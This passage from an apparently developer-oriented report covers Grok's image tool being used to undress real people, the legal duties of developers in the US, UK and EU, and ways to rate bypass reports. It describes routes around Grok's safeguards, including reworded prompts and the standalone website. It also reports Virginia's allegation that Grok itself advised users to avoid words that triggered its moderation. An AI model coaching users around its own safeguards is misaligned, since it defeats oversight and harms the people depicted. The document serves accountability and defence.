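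The restrictions applied to Grok on X, but people could reach the same capability elsewhere. For *Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed*, WIRED reporters in Britain and the United States used free accounts on Grok's website to remove the clothes from two pictures of men. The British version of the app asked one reporter for a year of birth, which checks the user's age but doesn't protect the person in the photograph. Bouchaud told WIRED that Grok's website could still make photorealistic nudity that Grok on X could not.

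Nine Reuters reporters then ran the two rounds of tests described earlier, in which Grok produced sexualised pictures for most prompts. Malwarebytes reports that in 31 of the 45 first-round cases where Grok did so, the reporters had told it that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the reporters agreed that Grok's public account was no longer producing such images in the same numbers.

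So the January changes worked best where the pictures were most visible. Private requests kept succeeding for months. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described sexualised pictures of well-known women that remained on Grok. That same month, Mindgard found that its altered prompt worked there.

### Why blaming misuse fails

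By then regulators in several countries were investigating, and on 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon became the first American states to sue. X's safety team responded the same day, as reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). The team said that people who tried to make such material had deliberately broken the terms of service and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It added that the company had promptly tightened its protections and now screens every prompt and every finished picture.

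Some users surely did try to get round the safeguards, particularly after January's restrictions. SpaceX is suing at least two people whom it accuses of using Grok to make CSAM, and the description may fit them. The statement also covers only sexual content involving minors and explicit pictures of real people. Many of CCDH's 3 million images, such as pictures of adults in bikinis, may be neither.

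But it conflicts with the evidence from December and early January. People typed short, open requests under other people's posts, and Grok published the results. AI Forensics lists "No circumvention required" among its reasons for holding the provider responsible. The Reuters reporters also disguised nothing and volunteered the facts that should have made Grok refuse. Virginia alleges that Grok advised users to avoid certain words that triggered its moderation, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026). If the state proves this, the product was helping users get around its own safeguards.

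These requests belong in different categories. X had rules against child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, so a user who asked for either made a plain prohibited request. But requests to put a real adult in a bikini were intended use, however unkind, until X announced a block on them on 14 January. X had just offered everyone a button for altering other people's pictures, and its system carried out such requests in public for weeks, so a user could reasonably have thought the feature was partly meant for them. None of the open requests was deliberate elicitation.

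The company also had reason to expect the problem. Consumer groups had complained about the tool in August, when it was harder to use on real people. By the time Musk announced one-click editing, users of his company's own network had spent weeks asking Grok to undress people.

Users who sexualised a classmate's photo still did wrong, and X was entitled to suspend them. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd*, an analysis of posts from 7 January, found that prolific posters produced a substantial part of the abuse, so suspensions could have reduced it. But the images in Bouchaud's collection came from about 8,500 users, who averaged fewer than three each, and suspending users would have left the same button under the same photographs for everyone else on X.

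### Changing the feature

The usual fix for a harmful output is a better filter, which works when the prompt or image shows what is forbidden. Neither shows whether the person pictured has consented. For example, a woman who sells swimwear may ask Grok to put her in one of her own bikinis, and a stranger may ask for the same edit of the same photo. A filter that allows her request also allows the stranger's. To tell them apart, the developer has to know who is in the photo and what that person has agreed to, or stop offering the edit.

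The quickest fix is to stop offering the edit, as X partly did when it blocked revealing clothing. The swimwear seller loses a convenience, but that loss is small compared with the harm to people who never agreed to appear. A developer can start with a broad restriction, such as blocking all edits to photos of people, and restore harmless kinds of edits as it finds ways to distinguish them from harmful ones. States have also tried to stop these images by law. Minnesota banned AI-generated fake nudes, and xAI challenged the law as unconstitutional. A federal appeals court temporarily blocked it in October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

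Changing a default preserves more of the feature. In a joint letter described in the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, a large group of attorneys general asked xAI to let every X user control whether Grok can edit their content. This control protects far more people if editing is off by default, because most users never look through their settings. It can still fail when someone posts a picture of another person. For example, a man who uploads a photo of his former girlfriend can allow others to edit it or edit it himself.

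A consent rule closes that gap in policy. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) forbids users from editing pictures of any real person without that person's explicit consent. But such a rule achieves little if the product doesn't enforce it, as X's own rules against non-consensual nudity show. A developer could enforce consent by allowing edits to a face only after the person pictured has confirmed them, perhaps through a live selfie matched to the photo. Requiring this for every edit would be impractical, since a user would need confirmation from everyone in a group photo just to brighten it. It would make more sense to require confirmation only for edits that change a person's body or clothing, or put them in a sexual or degrading scene, and to refuse sexual edits of anyone who might be a child even with confirmation.

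The developer can also change where the picture appears. Grok's replies were public by default, often appearing under the post of the person being humiliated. Showing the picture only to the user who requested it would have removed the audience and much of the point of the harassment. Users could still have saved the picture and sent it around a school.

The Centre for Information Resilience points out that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which had basic safeguards, were far less visibly abused than Grok. Part of the difference may be that their pictures don't appear automatically on a social network, where researchers can count them. Reuters reporters avoided this problem by sending the same prompts to each system, and their test showed that rival companies' systems could refuse prompts that Grok accepted.

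After any of these changes, the developer should run ordinary requests through every route to the model, including the website, the phone apps and the API. Staff can use photos of fully dressed, consenting adult colleagues and tell the system that the person in the photo has not agreed to the edit. If the developer had run this test on Grok's website on 14 January, it would have found within minutes what WIRED's reporters found.

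## What does the law require of the developer?

A developer can decide how cautious to make its editing tools, but it can't opt out of its legal duties, most of which concern CSAM and intimate image abuse. A gory picture of a fictional adult usually triggers no duty to report or remove it, whether the user got it by accident or after weeks of effort.

The developer's duties depend more on what the image shows and where it is than on how it was made. A platform that receives a valid removal request has 48 hours to take the image down, whether the maker used a disguised prompt or a one-click button. The duties also depend heavily on the kind of service. Lawmakers wrote many of these rules for social networks, which carry one user's content to others, so the rules fit poorly when a chatbot gives a picture to one person in private.

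### Reporting CSAM in the United States

Under section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, online providers must report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that runs a national tip line and passes reports to the police. A provider must report as soon as reasonably possible after it gains actual knowledge of facts that point to an offence, for example, from a user's complaint or a reviewer's finding.

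The statute covers electronic communication services and remote computing services, the latter being services that store or process data for the public. It probably applies to a hosted generator that keeps its users' uploads and the images they generate, but probably not to a company that only publishes a model for others to download. Such a company would rarely learn what people make with the model.

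AI-generated pictures can count as CSAM under federal law, which covers a computer-generated image that is indistinguishable from one of a real child in sexually explicit conduct, and a picture altered to show an identifiable child in such conduct. An obscene cartoon of a child may break a separate law, but breaking that law doesn't trigger the reporting duty. The duty covers *apparent* offences, so reviewers don't have to settle hard cases as a court would.

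If the safeguards blocked a request for CSAM, there may be no image to report. The statute allows but doesn't require providers to report facts suggesting that someone may be planning an offence. A request that came with an uploaded photograph of a child is a strong candidate for a voluntary report, because a real child may be in danger.

Providers have wide discretion over what to put in a report. A report on a generated image is more useful if it states that the image is AI-made and whether the user uploaded a photograph of a child. Without these details, investigators may spend days looking for a child who doesn't exist, or overlook a real child.

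#### Keeping the evidence

A provider must preserve the contents of a report for a year after submitting it. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this period from 90 days. The provider must also keep other reasonably accessible files that give context. For an image generator, these would plausibly include the user's prompt, the rewritten prompt, the uploads and the earlier turns of the conversation.

Preserving reported material can conflict with a product's normal deletion schedule. If a chatbot erases conversations after 30 days, or whenever a user closes an account, staff need a way to exempt the reported material. They must also store it securely and let as few people as possible see it.

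A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report CSAM can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure and up to $1 million for a later one. The limits for smaller providers are $600,000 and $850,000. The duty to report applies only once a provider knows about the material, and the statute does not require anyone to search for it, so a company that doesn't search may never have to report.

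### The American 48-hour rule

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. It includes "digital forgeries", meaning intimate images of identifiable people that software has made or altered and that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones. Covered platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process.

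The person in the image, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed removal request. It must identify the image, state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent, and give contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule. A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable for doing so, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

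A covered platform is a public website, app or online service that mainly provides a forum for content from its users. The definition also includes services that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images as part of their business. It excludes email providers, broadband providers and sites that mostly offer material they choose themselves.

The rule plainly covers X. It is much less likely to cover a chatbot that shows each picture only to the person who asked for it, because the chatbot isn't mainly a forum. A developer that adds a public gallery or social feed is more likely to meet the definition, and should have a removal process ready before launch. A developer the rule doesn't cover may still have to help indirectly, since a victim who gets one copy removed will also want to stop the generator from making another.

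### Britain's gap for private chatbots

In Britain, the main law is the Online Safety Act 2023. It requires a service where users can encounter each other's material to assess the risk of illegal content and give users an easy way to report it. The Act calls the worst kinds "priority illegal content", which includes CSAM and intimate image abuse. The service must take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering priority illegal content and must remove it quickly once aware of it.

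In February 2026, Ofcom (2026), the regulator that enforces the Act, explained that a chatbot is outside the Act if its users can't interact with each other, if it doesn't search several websites or databases for its answers, and if it can't generate pornography.

The Act doesn't cover everything that a regulated chatbot makes. An image that a chatbot creates without searching the internet is generally covered only if users can share it with other users of the service or if it is pornographic. The rule for pornography requires age checks, which keep children from seeing the images but don't protect the person depicted.

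A chatbot provider's duties under the Act depend partly on whether users can share pictures with each other on its service. If a chatbot that makes a fake nude of a woman also lets users post pictures to a feed that other users see, its provider must deal with the picture as illegal content. If the chatbot shows the picture only to the man who asked for it, the provider may have to check that he is an adult, but the Act does not require it to stop the picture from being made. He can then send it to the woman's colleagues through another company's service.

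#### The power to close it

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, gives ministers a way to close the gap. Section 248 lets them amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to cover any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small part of the service. They could require such services to assess risks, prevent illegal content and report child sexual exploitation. They could also let Ofcom demand information from these services and fine them, including those based abroad.

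Those duties do not exist yet. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the government opened a consultation on 8 December about which services to cover and what to require of them. The consultation includes image, video and audio generators and closes on 26 January 2027. The government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Ministers must therefore still give Parliament a progress report by 31 December 2026, which section 249 requires unless they produce draft regulations first.

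#### Removing images in Britain

Britain now has a 48-hour rule too, in section 100 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Since 29 June, it has applied to search engines and services where users share content. A report must come from the person in the image or someone acting for them. It must identify the content, give contact details and declare that the report is true and made in good faith.

The service must take the image down as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours at the latest. This duty also covers any other content the service identifies as "the same, or substantially the same". That is broader than the American rule on identical copies, and the difference matters because a harasser can easily crop or lightly redraw a generated image. The 48-hour duty doesn't apply if the service considers the image not to be illegal intimate content, or considers the person reporting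 it to be neither the subject nor the subject's representative. People who make these reports must have access to a faster complaints procedure.

If Ofcom finds a breach, it can issue a confirmation decision, a final ruling that may order the company to take specific steps. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that failing to follow an order about intimate images can now be a crime. Ministers may also appoint trusted organisations to report such images and set up a register of images that services would have to block.

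The rules are still expanding. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had weeks left to introduce protections against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In a letter to Lord Davies about changes to the bill, Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt (2026) restated the government's plan to make creating or requesting such images priority offences. Services covered by the Online Safety Act would then have to act against the creation of these images as well as their spread.

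### When supplying the generator is a crime

The duties above concern images, but Britain has also made it a crime to supply some of the tools that make them. This law can apply to a developer even if its chatbot falls outside the Online Safety Act.

Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a nudification tool, meaning something for use as a generator of "purported intimate images". Part 7 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines such an image, broadly, as an intimate picture that looks like a photograph or film of a person but isn't one, or isn't only one. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

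The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the developer made or supplied the tool for that use, not what the developer privately intended. A reasonable person would think so of a site that advertises "undress anyone", even if its terms forbid non-consensual pictures.

General-purpose generators are harder to judge. If a company blocks nude edits of real people and a researcher needs three weeks to get past the block, a reasonable person probably wouldn't think the company was supplying a nudification tool. A prosecutor has a much better argument if a company offers one-click editing and leaves it running after weeks of reports that people use it to undress strangers. The offence didn't exist when people used Grok this way in January, so no court has had to apply it to those events.

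Consent is relevant only to the defence, so even a developer whose app makes nude pictures only of consenting adults could need to rely on it. To escape conviction, an accused developer must prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the tool from being used to make such images without consent. This is demanding, because leaving out one easy and obvious safeguard could defeat the defence. The developer would also have to show how the app checks consent. A tick-box is unlikely to be enough, because it records only the user's unverified claim that the person pictured consented.

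Internet services that store users' uploads have separate protection. A site that hosts AI models commits no offence by storing a nudification tool it doesn't know about, provided it removes the tool promptly once it knows. Reporting such a tool to the site therefore has legal consequences even if nobody has sent the site a harmful picture.

Company directors and managers can be personally guilty if the company commits the offence with their consent or connivance. Section 250 also makes an organisation guilty of offences that its senior managers commit within their authority, except for some conduct abroad. The Home Office's police guidance on the new offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026), is non-statutory, and courts will have to decide what counts as "all reasonable steps".

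#### Tools for making CSAM

A second offence covers anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. Osborne Clarke explain that it targets models optimised to produce CSAM. Such models were previously legal, even though the images were not. The offence is broader than the first in that it also criminalises possession, and the maximum sentence is five years.

This offence was not yet in force in the version of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* published in August, which gave no start date. Once it is in force, a developer that finds a retrained copy of its own open model on a criminal forum and downloads it to study could itself be guilty of possession. There are defences for acts done to prevent or investigate crime, but the developer would have to prove that one applied.

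### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to the generator itself, so a private chatbot can't escape it just because users don't share pictures there. Breaking the Act's new ban on generators of CSAM and non-consensual intimate images can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. (Lower limits apply to small companies.)

Article 50 of the Act also requires providers of generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses a generator professionally to make a deepfake must normally disclose that the image is artificial. A mark can help an investigator trace a harmful image, but it doesn't make the image lawful or stop a fake nude from humiliating the woman it shows.

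The Act places further duties on providers of the largest general-purpose models, those that pose what it calls systemic risk. These providers must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include serious harm to someone's health and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A failure that let thousands of people make fake nude images of strangers might qualify, but a single gory picture rarely would.

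The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online services that carry or store other people's information. A hosting service, which stores content at its users' request, must let anyone report illegal content and must handle the reports promptly and carefully. The DSA sets no 48-hour limit, but a hosting service that knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly can lose its protection from liability. If a hosting service suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, it must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities.

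An uploaded photograph easily fits the definition of hosted content. Whether a generated picture fits is less certain, because the user asked for it but didn't supply it. If the user posts the picture on a social network, the network is clearly hosting it.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the serious risks their services create and take measures against them. They must do this at least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. A button that edits any photograph on the platform seems a clear example. A company that breaks the DSA can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

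### Ofcom's investigation of X

The pictures that Grok made and posted on X in December 2025 and January 2026 were the first big test of the British rules. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. A week later it began sending the company legally binding demands for information.

Ofcom is investigating whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal images on its platform, protected people in the UK from them and took them down quickly. It also planned to examine whether X kept children away from pornography. How Grok's image model worked is relevant to these questions, but the legal duties belong to X as a social network.

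The gap for chatbots limited the case almost at once. On 3 February Ofcom announced that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, which xAI provided. It could consider only whether that service had adequate age checks for pornography. If the same model made the same image inside and outside the standalone service, Ofcom could therefore pursue the company only over the one made outside.

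According to the latest update (14 October) to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had found that accounts without a verified adult owner could, in certain circumstances, still reach pornography behind X's age gates. X corrected this fault, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok, after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the parts of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without making any finding on them, so that it could concentrate on illegal content. It may return to those parts if new information emerges.

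Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had neither cleared X nor accused it of a breach. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke its duties, it will issue a provisional notice with its evidence, and X can respond before any final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies or advertisers to withdraw from the site, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom said in October that it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

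The slow pace is partly deliberate, because Ofcom has to give X a full opportunity to answer and a rushed decision might be overturned on appeal. But the case has not yet helped a woman whose picture Grok altered in early January. The 48-hour rule is more useful to her than a fine at the end of an investigation, because she can use it without waiting for a regulator.

#### Other authorities

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully in developing and running Grok, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated pictures. A photograph of a real person is normally personal data wherever the editing happens, so this investigation can cover the generator in a way that Ofcom's can't.

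The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January under its DSA powers over large platforms. In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued in November. Each authority is enforcing a different law, so a finding by one won't settle the other cases. For example, X could have responded quickly enough to satisfy Ofcom and still have misused personal data.

### Testing for CSAM

Developers test most safeguards by trying to defeat them. When a test defeats the safeguards against child sexual abuse material, it produces an illegal image. Ofcom notes that in Britain it is illegal to possess intimate or sexual images of under-18s, even if the images are artificial. A developer may therefore have to choose between leaving its filters partly untested and risking a crime.

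#### What Britain allows

In November 2025 the British government announced a legal change that would let "authorised testers", including technology firms and child safety charities, check models for their ability to make CSAM before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Lord Hanson, speaking for the government in the *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2025), presented the change as a defence for authorised people who test and investigate such technology.

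Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, let a minister create defences by regulation for people whom the minister has authorised. The sections do not themselves permit testing. A company needs both a regulation that covers its work and an authorisation in its own name, and until it has both, the ordinary criminal law applies to its tests.

The power covers investigating whether someone has made or adapted a technology to produce prohibited material, and testing whether a technology could be used to produce it. The developer of an ordinary generator needs the second. An authorisation can carry conditions and fees, and the minister can suspend or withdraw it. Breaking a condition can be made a crime punishable by a fine.

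Besides CSAM, the list of offences includes extreme pornography and creating, requesting or sharing fake intimate images of adults, so regulations could protect tests for those as well. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* adds that ministers could let suitable organisations possess CSAM-making models to learn what the models can do and prevent future crimes.

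Under an older defence in the Protection of Children Act 1978, someone who makes an indecent image of a child is not guilty if they prove that it was necessary for preventing, detecting or investigating crime. A safety tester might argue that this describes their work, but they could do so only after being charged, and would have to persuade a court that the image was necessary. Authorisation avoids this by settling the question before the test begins.

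#### What American law allows

The main federal possession offence, section 2252A of title 18, has a narrow defence for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly either took reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. This could protect a user who received one such picture by accident, but not a developer that deliberately ran a prompt 300 times and kept the results for measurement.

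The duty to report to NCMEC does not authorise testing either. Federal law gives providers some protection from lawsuits and charges over material they handle when reporting and preserving it, but making new images to measure how often a safeguard fails is a different activity. An American developer should assume that it may not make such images unless its lawyers have obtained clear permission from the authorities that could prosecute it.

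The developer can still test the parts separately. Besides running prohibited requests with the generator disconnected, staff can use images of invented adults to measure how well the system blocks nudity, and ordinary pictures of fully clothed children to measure how well it recognises children. These tests can expose a serious failure without anyone creating an illegal picture, but they don't prove that the parts work together, since a filter might recognise a child in a school photograph and miss the same child in an abusive image.

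#### Researchers acting in good faith

Acting in good faith protects outside researchers less than many of them probably expect. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That policy concerns access to computers, so it doesn't cover possession of CSAM that a researcher obtains along the way.

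Similarly, a developer that runs a bug bounty can promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts, but it can't exempt them from criminal law. A programme that invites reports about image safeguards should therefore tell people plainly not to test for CSAM, and should accept reports that don't include an image.

Tests for intimate image abuse are easier to arrange lawfully. The British offence of creating a fake intimate image applies when the person shown doesn't consent and the maker doesn't reasonably believe that they do, so researchers can use adult volunteers who have agreed in writing to the particular test. The researchers should still store the images securely and delete them on an agreed date, because sharing one without consent would be a separate offence.

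An open-ended prompt can produce an illegal image that nobody asked for. A researcher who sees a sexualised image of a child should stop, avoid copying or forwarding it, and get legal advice at once. In Britain, members of the public can report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) anonymously to the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove it.

### Duties by event

| Event | Duty | Deadline | Who must act |
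|---|---|---|---|
| US provider learns of apparent CSAM | Report it to NCMEC | As soon as reasonably possible | Provider of an electronic communication or remote computing service |
| Provider submits a report to NCMEC | Preserve the report's contents and related files securely | One year from the report | The same provider |
| Person depicted sends a valid request under the Take It Down Act | Remove the intimate image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies | 48 hours | Covered platform |
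| Person depicted reports an intimate image in the UK | Remove it and any substantially identical content the service identifies | As soon as reasonably practicable, at most 48 hours | Service where users share content; search engines must remove it from results |
| Ofcom orders steps on intimate images in a final decision | Carry out the steps | The date in the decision | Company or person named in the decision |
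| UK model-hosting site learns that a user has uploaded a nudification tool | Remove it or disable access, to keep its legal protection | Promptly | Hosting site |
| Company supplies a generator that could count as a nudification tool in the UK | Take all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual images, to have a defence | Before supply, and for as long as it continues | Maker or supplier |
| Company offers an image generator in the EU | Have adequate safeguards against CSAM and non-consensual intimate images | Since 2 December 2026 | Provider of the generator |
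| Someone reports illegal content in the EU | Assess the report and act on it | Promptly, with no fixed number of hours | Hosting service |
| Hosting service in the EU suspects a crime that threatens life or safety | Inform the police or judicial authorities | Promptly | Hosting service |
| Company wants to test a model for CSAM in the UK under the new defence | Obtain authorisation under regulations that cover the test | Before the test | Developer or outside tester |

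## How should a report be rated and handled?

The law sets deadlines for some images of children and some intimate images. For most other reports, the developer has to decide which to handle first and what to do about each one.

Severity means how much harm an image has done and how much more is likely to follow. It determines how fast the developer must act, while the image's origin determines what needs repair. Using one label for both leads to mistakes. If a company files every bypass of its safeguards under "user misconduct", a report of a fake nude can wait for weeks because the user had to work hard to get around them. Staff can also usually rate severity soon after a report arrives, but finding the origin may take days and is sometimes impossible.

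### How Microsoft classifies problems

Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems* rates security flaws as critical, important, moderate or low. A hidden instruction that lets an attacker steal another user's data is critical if it works without the victim doing anything, and important if the victim has to click on something. An attack that reveals only whether a public record was in the training data is rated low.

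Microsoft does not rate content problems and decides only whether each one is in scope for investigation. Its staff consider how detailed the model's response was, whether the information is available elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the model. The categories of content problem include graphic sexual material, hate speech, self-harm, and content that incites or glorifies violence. A picture of a mutilated body that does not incite or glorify violence does not clearly fit any of these, though Microsoft describes the list as incomplete. The company's security team cannot accept reports of CSAM and directs people to the reporting tools in its products or to a separate web page.

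This is an improvement on 2023, when Microsoft rejected Josh McDuffie's prompt because it wasn't a security vulnerability. But if 200 reports are in scope, staff still don't know which to open first without severity ratings. Microsoft says it leaves these out "at this stage", so it may add them later.

#### The four levels in its content filters

Microsoft does grade content in the filters that it supplies to companies building on its AI platform, Foundry. Microsoft divides hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm into four levels each. These are some of its examples for images:

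| Level | Violence | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Wounds, surgical treatment, toy guns | Hugging, non-sexual nudity |
| Low | Light injuries, unrealistic corpses, weapons on display | Suggestive poses, nudity in artwork |
| Medium | Autopsies, crime or death scenes | Erotic scenes without visible penetration |
| High | Graphic injuries, dismemberment, decapitation | Explicit sexual acts, child sexual abuse |

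A customer chooses the level at which the filter starts flagging content. A threshold of "low" is the strictest choice because it flags everything rated low or above, but Microsoft's documentation calls it the least restrictive. In a blog post about jailbreaks, Microsoft (2024) advised customers to choose the most restrictive setting that suits their product. A customer who followed both pages literally would flag only the worst images.

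The levels describe what a picture shows, which is enough for a filter, but assessing a report also requires facts about the people involved. Pornography with invented adults and the sexual abuse of a real child are both rated "high". A pupil's edited picture of a real teacher in a bikini would probably be rated "low", although it could do far more harm than a beheading on a horror poster.

### Does a bypass have a severity of its own?

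In the same post, Microsoft argues that a jailbreak should have no severity of its own, because severity depends on which safeguard failed and what happened as a result. Microsoft considers an incident limited if only one user sees the harmful content, and more severe if other people can see it or if the system takes automated actions.

Rating a report by how many people saw the image works fairly well for gore but badly for a fake nude, because the only viewer may be the harasser, who can send the picture to everyone the woman it depicts knows.

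Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rates the bypass itself in a draft framework for cyberattacks published in July 2026. It scores how far the bypass extends an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it works on, and how easy it is to find and to turn into an attack. The result is a level from 0 to 4, which staff can use their judgement to raise but not to lower. The two companies disagree less than they seem to, since Anthropic gives a bypass 0 if it adds nothing to what attackers can already do, although Anthropic also counts harm that has not happened yet.

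That difference matters for images because careful researchers tend to report mild examples. Suppose a researcher finds a way past the nudity filter and demonstrates it with an invented adult to avoid hurting anyone. If the developer rates only that picture, the report will wait longer than one from a reckless researcher who depicted a real actress. The developer should instead rate a bypass by the worst image it could plausibly produce, until tests show that other safeguards would stop that image.

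### What OpenAI's bounty accepts

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) listed three areas:

- AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks for a user, when they take harmful actions. If the cause is an outsider's hidden text, the attack must work at least half the time.
- Leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information.
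- Ways round its account controls, such as evading a ban.

Jailbreaks are out of scope, and so are general bypasses of the content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. OpenAI runs private programmes for particular dangers, including one for biology that pays up to $50,000 for a bypass. It may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and it can fix them with specific steps. A researcher with a reliable method for making fake nudes could reasonably apply under that exception, but one whose method produces gory pictures of invented adults would have a weaker case.

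OpenAI explained such exclusions in the 2024 rules of its older security bounty, writing that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. This is true of an association that a generator learned from millions of pictures, but less true of a missing check on uploads. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google's bounty similarly excludes jailbreaks, but the company encourages researchers to report them by other means.

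#### Where a graphic image goes instead

OpenAI tells users to report a graphic image in ChatGPT by pressing the thumbs-down button under the message, tapping "Select an issue" and choosing "Safety or Legal concern". Anyone else can use OpenAI's *Report Content* web form, which has fields for links to the content, an explanation and any law the reporter thinks it breaks. OpenAI says people who submit the form should receive confirmation.

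For CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Ireland and used OpenAI's reporting form in September 2025 to report 20 harmful replies about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Two weeks later they had received one response, which did not identify the report it was answering. The test used one account and covered only text replies, and OpenAI may have improved its process since. But Mindgard got only an automated reply when it reported its altered prompt in May 2026.

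Other companies have similar problems. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe how Barton-Cooper wrote to SpaceXAI's safety address in October 2025 about a method that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. They also tried the thumbs-down button in Google's product, but got no acknowledgement and had no way to describe a method rather than a single reply. Both work in AI safety research, and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so they have a professional interest in better reporting channels.

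A company can reasonably decline to pay for reports of graphic images. This becomes a problem when the company also fails to act on unpaid reports, because a researcher can then get a fix only by going to a journalist.

### A rating for image reports

A developer can rate an image by its harm to real people, its legality, how many further images the developer expects, and how easily others can repeat the request. Harm and legality set the starting rating.

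| Level | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Critical | Apparent CSAM, a sexual image of a real person without consent, or an image that endangers someone's life |
| High | Any other unlawful image, a hateful image, or one that degrades or threatens an identifiable person |
| Moderate | A graphic image that breaks the rules but shows no real person |
| Low | A mild breach of the rules, such as a suggestive picture of an invented adult |

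Staff then raise a low or moderate case by one level if they expect at least 100 such images a week. They also raise it if a short text that anyone can paste produces the image more than 20% of the time, even if few people have used it so far. These thresholds are starting points that each developer should adjust to its own traffic.

The number of people affected never raises a case to critical on its own, because the level mainly decides which case staff open first. Opening a victim's case first makes distressed viewers wait perhaps an hour, while delaying the victim's case by an hour could let a picture spread beyond anyone's control. Enough distressed viewers may eventually outweigh one victim, and the person in charge can still raise an exceptional case by judgement, as in Anthropic's framework.

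How an image came about affects its level only by changing the expected numbers. An accident caused by a popular phrase will keep happening without anyone trying, while a method that takes three weeks of work probably won't spread. The level also doesn't measure blame, so the researcher's fake nude, which scored 0 on the earlier test of the developer's responsibility, would be rated critical here.

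Developers should also publish their rating rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies usually grade bypasses by criteria outsiders can't see, and have a reason to understate how serious a bypass is. They suggest letting an independent expert hear appeals.

#### Three invented reports

Suppose a user asks for a workshop safety poster and gets a realistic severed hand. Logs show 200,000 weekly uses of the same neutral phrase. In a replay test, 10 of 2,000 runs produce a similar picture, a rate of 0.5%. The expected weekly total is therefore 200,000 × 0.005 = 1,000 harmful images, with a 95% range of about 480 to 1,840. The rating starts at moderate because the injured person is invented, but rises to high because of the expected number of harmful images.

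A security researcher reports a long, difficult exchange that produces equally gory pictures half the time. The logs show 20 uses in the past week, so the expected number is 20 × 0.5 = 10 images, and the case stays at moderate. If staff ranked the two reports by success rate, they would put the researcher's method first, because it is a hundred times as reliable as the phrase, although it produces a hundredth as many images. The rating should change if the method spreads. If someone condensed it into a text that 20,000 people pasted, it would produce 10,000 images at the same success rate.

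In the third case, a father reports that a classmate has used a photograph of his 12-year-old daughter to make a sexual image of her. There is one image, and nobody knows how often the same request would work. The case is critical and outranks the other two. Staff don't need to know how often the request works to classify the case, and they must not test it to find out.

### From the first reply to the repair

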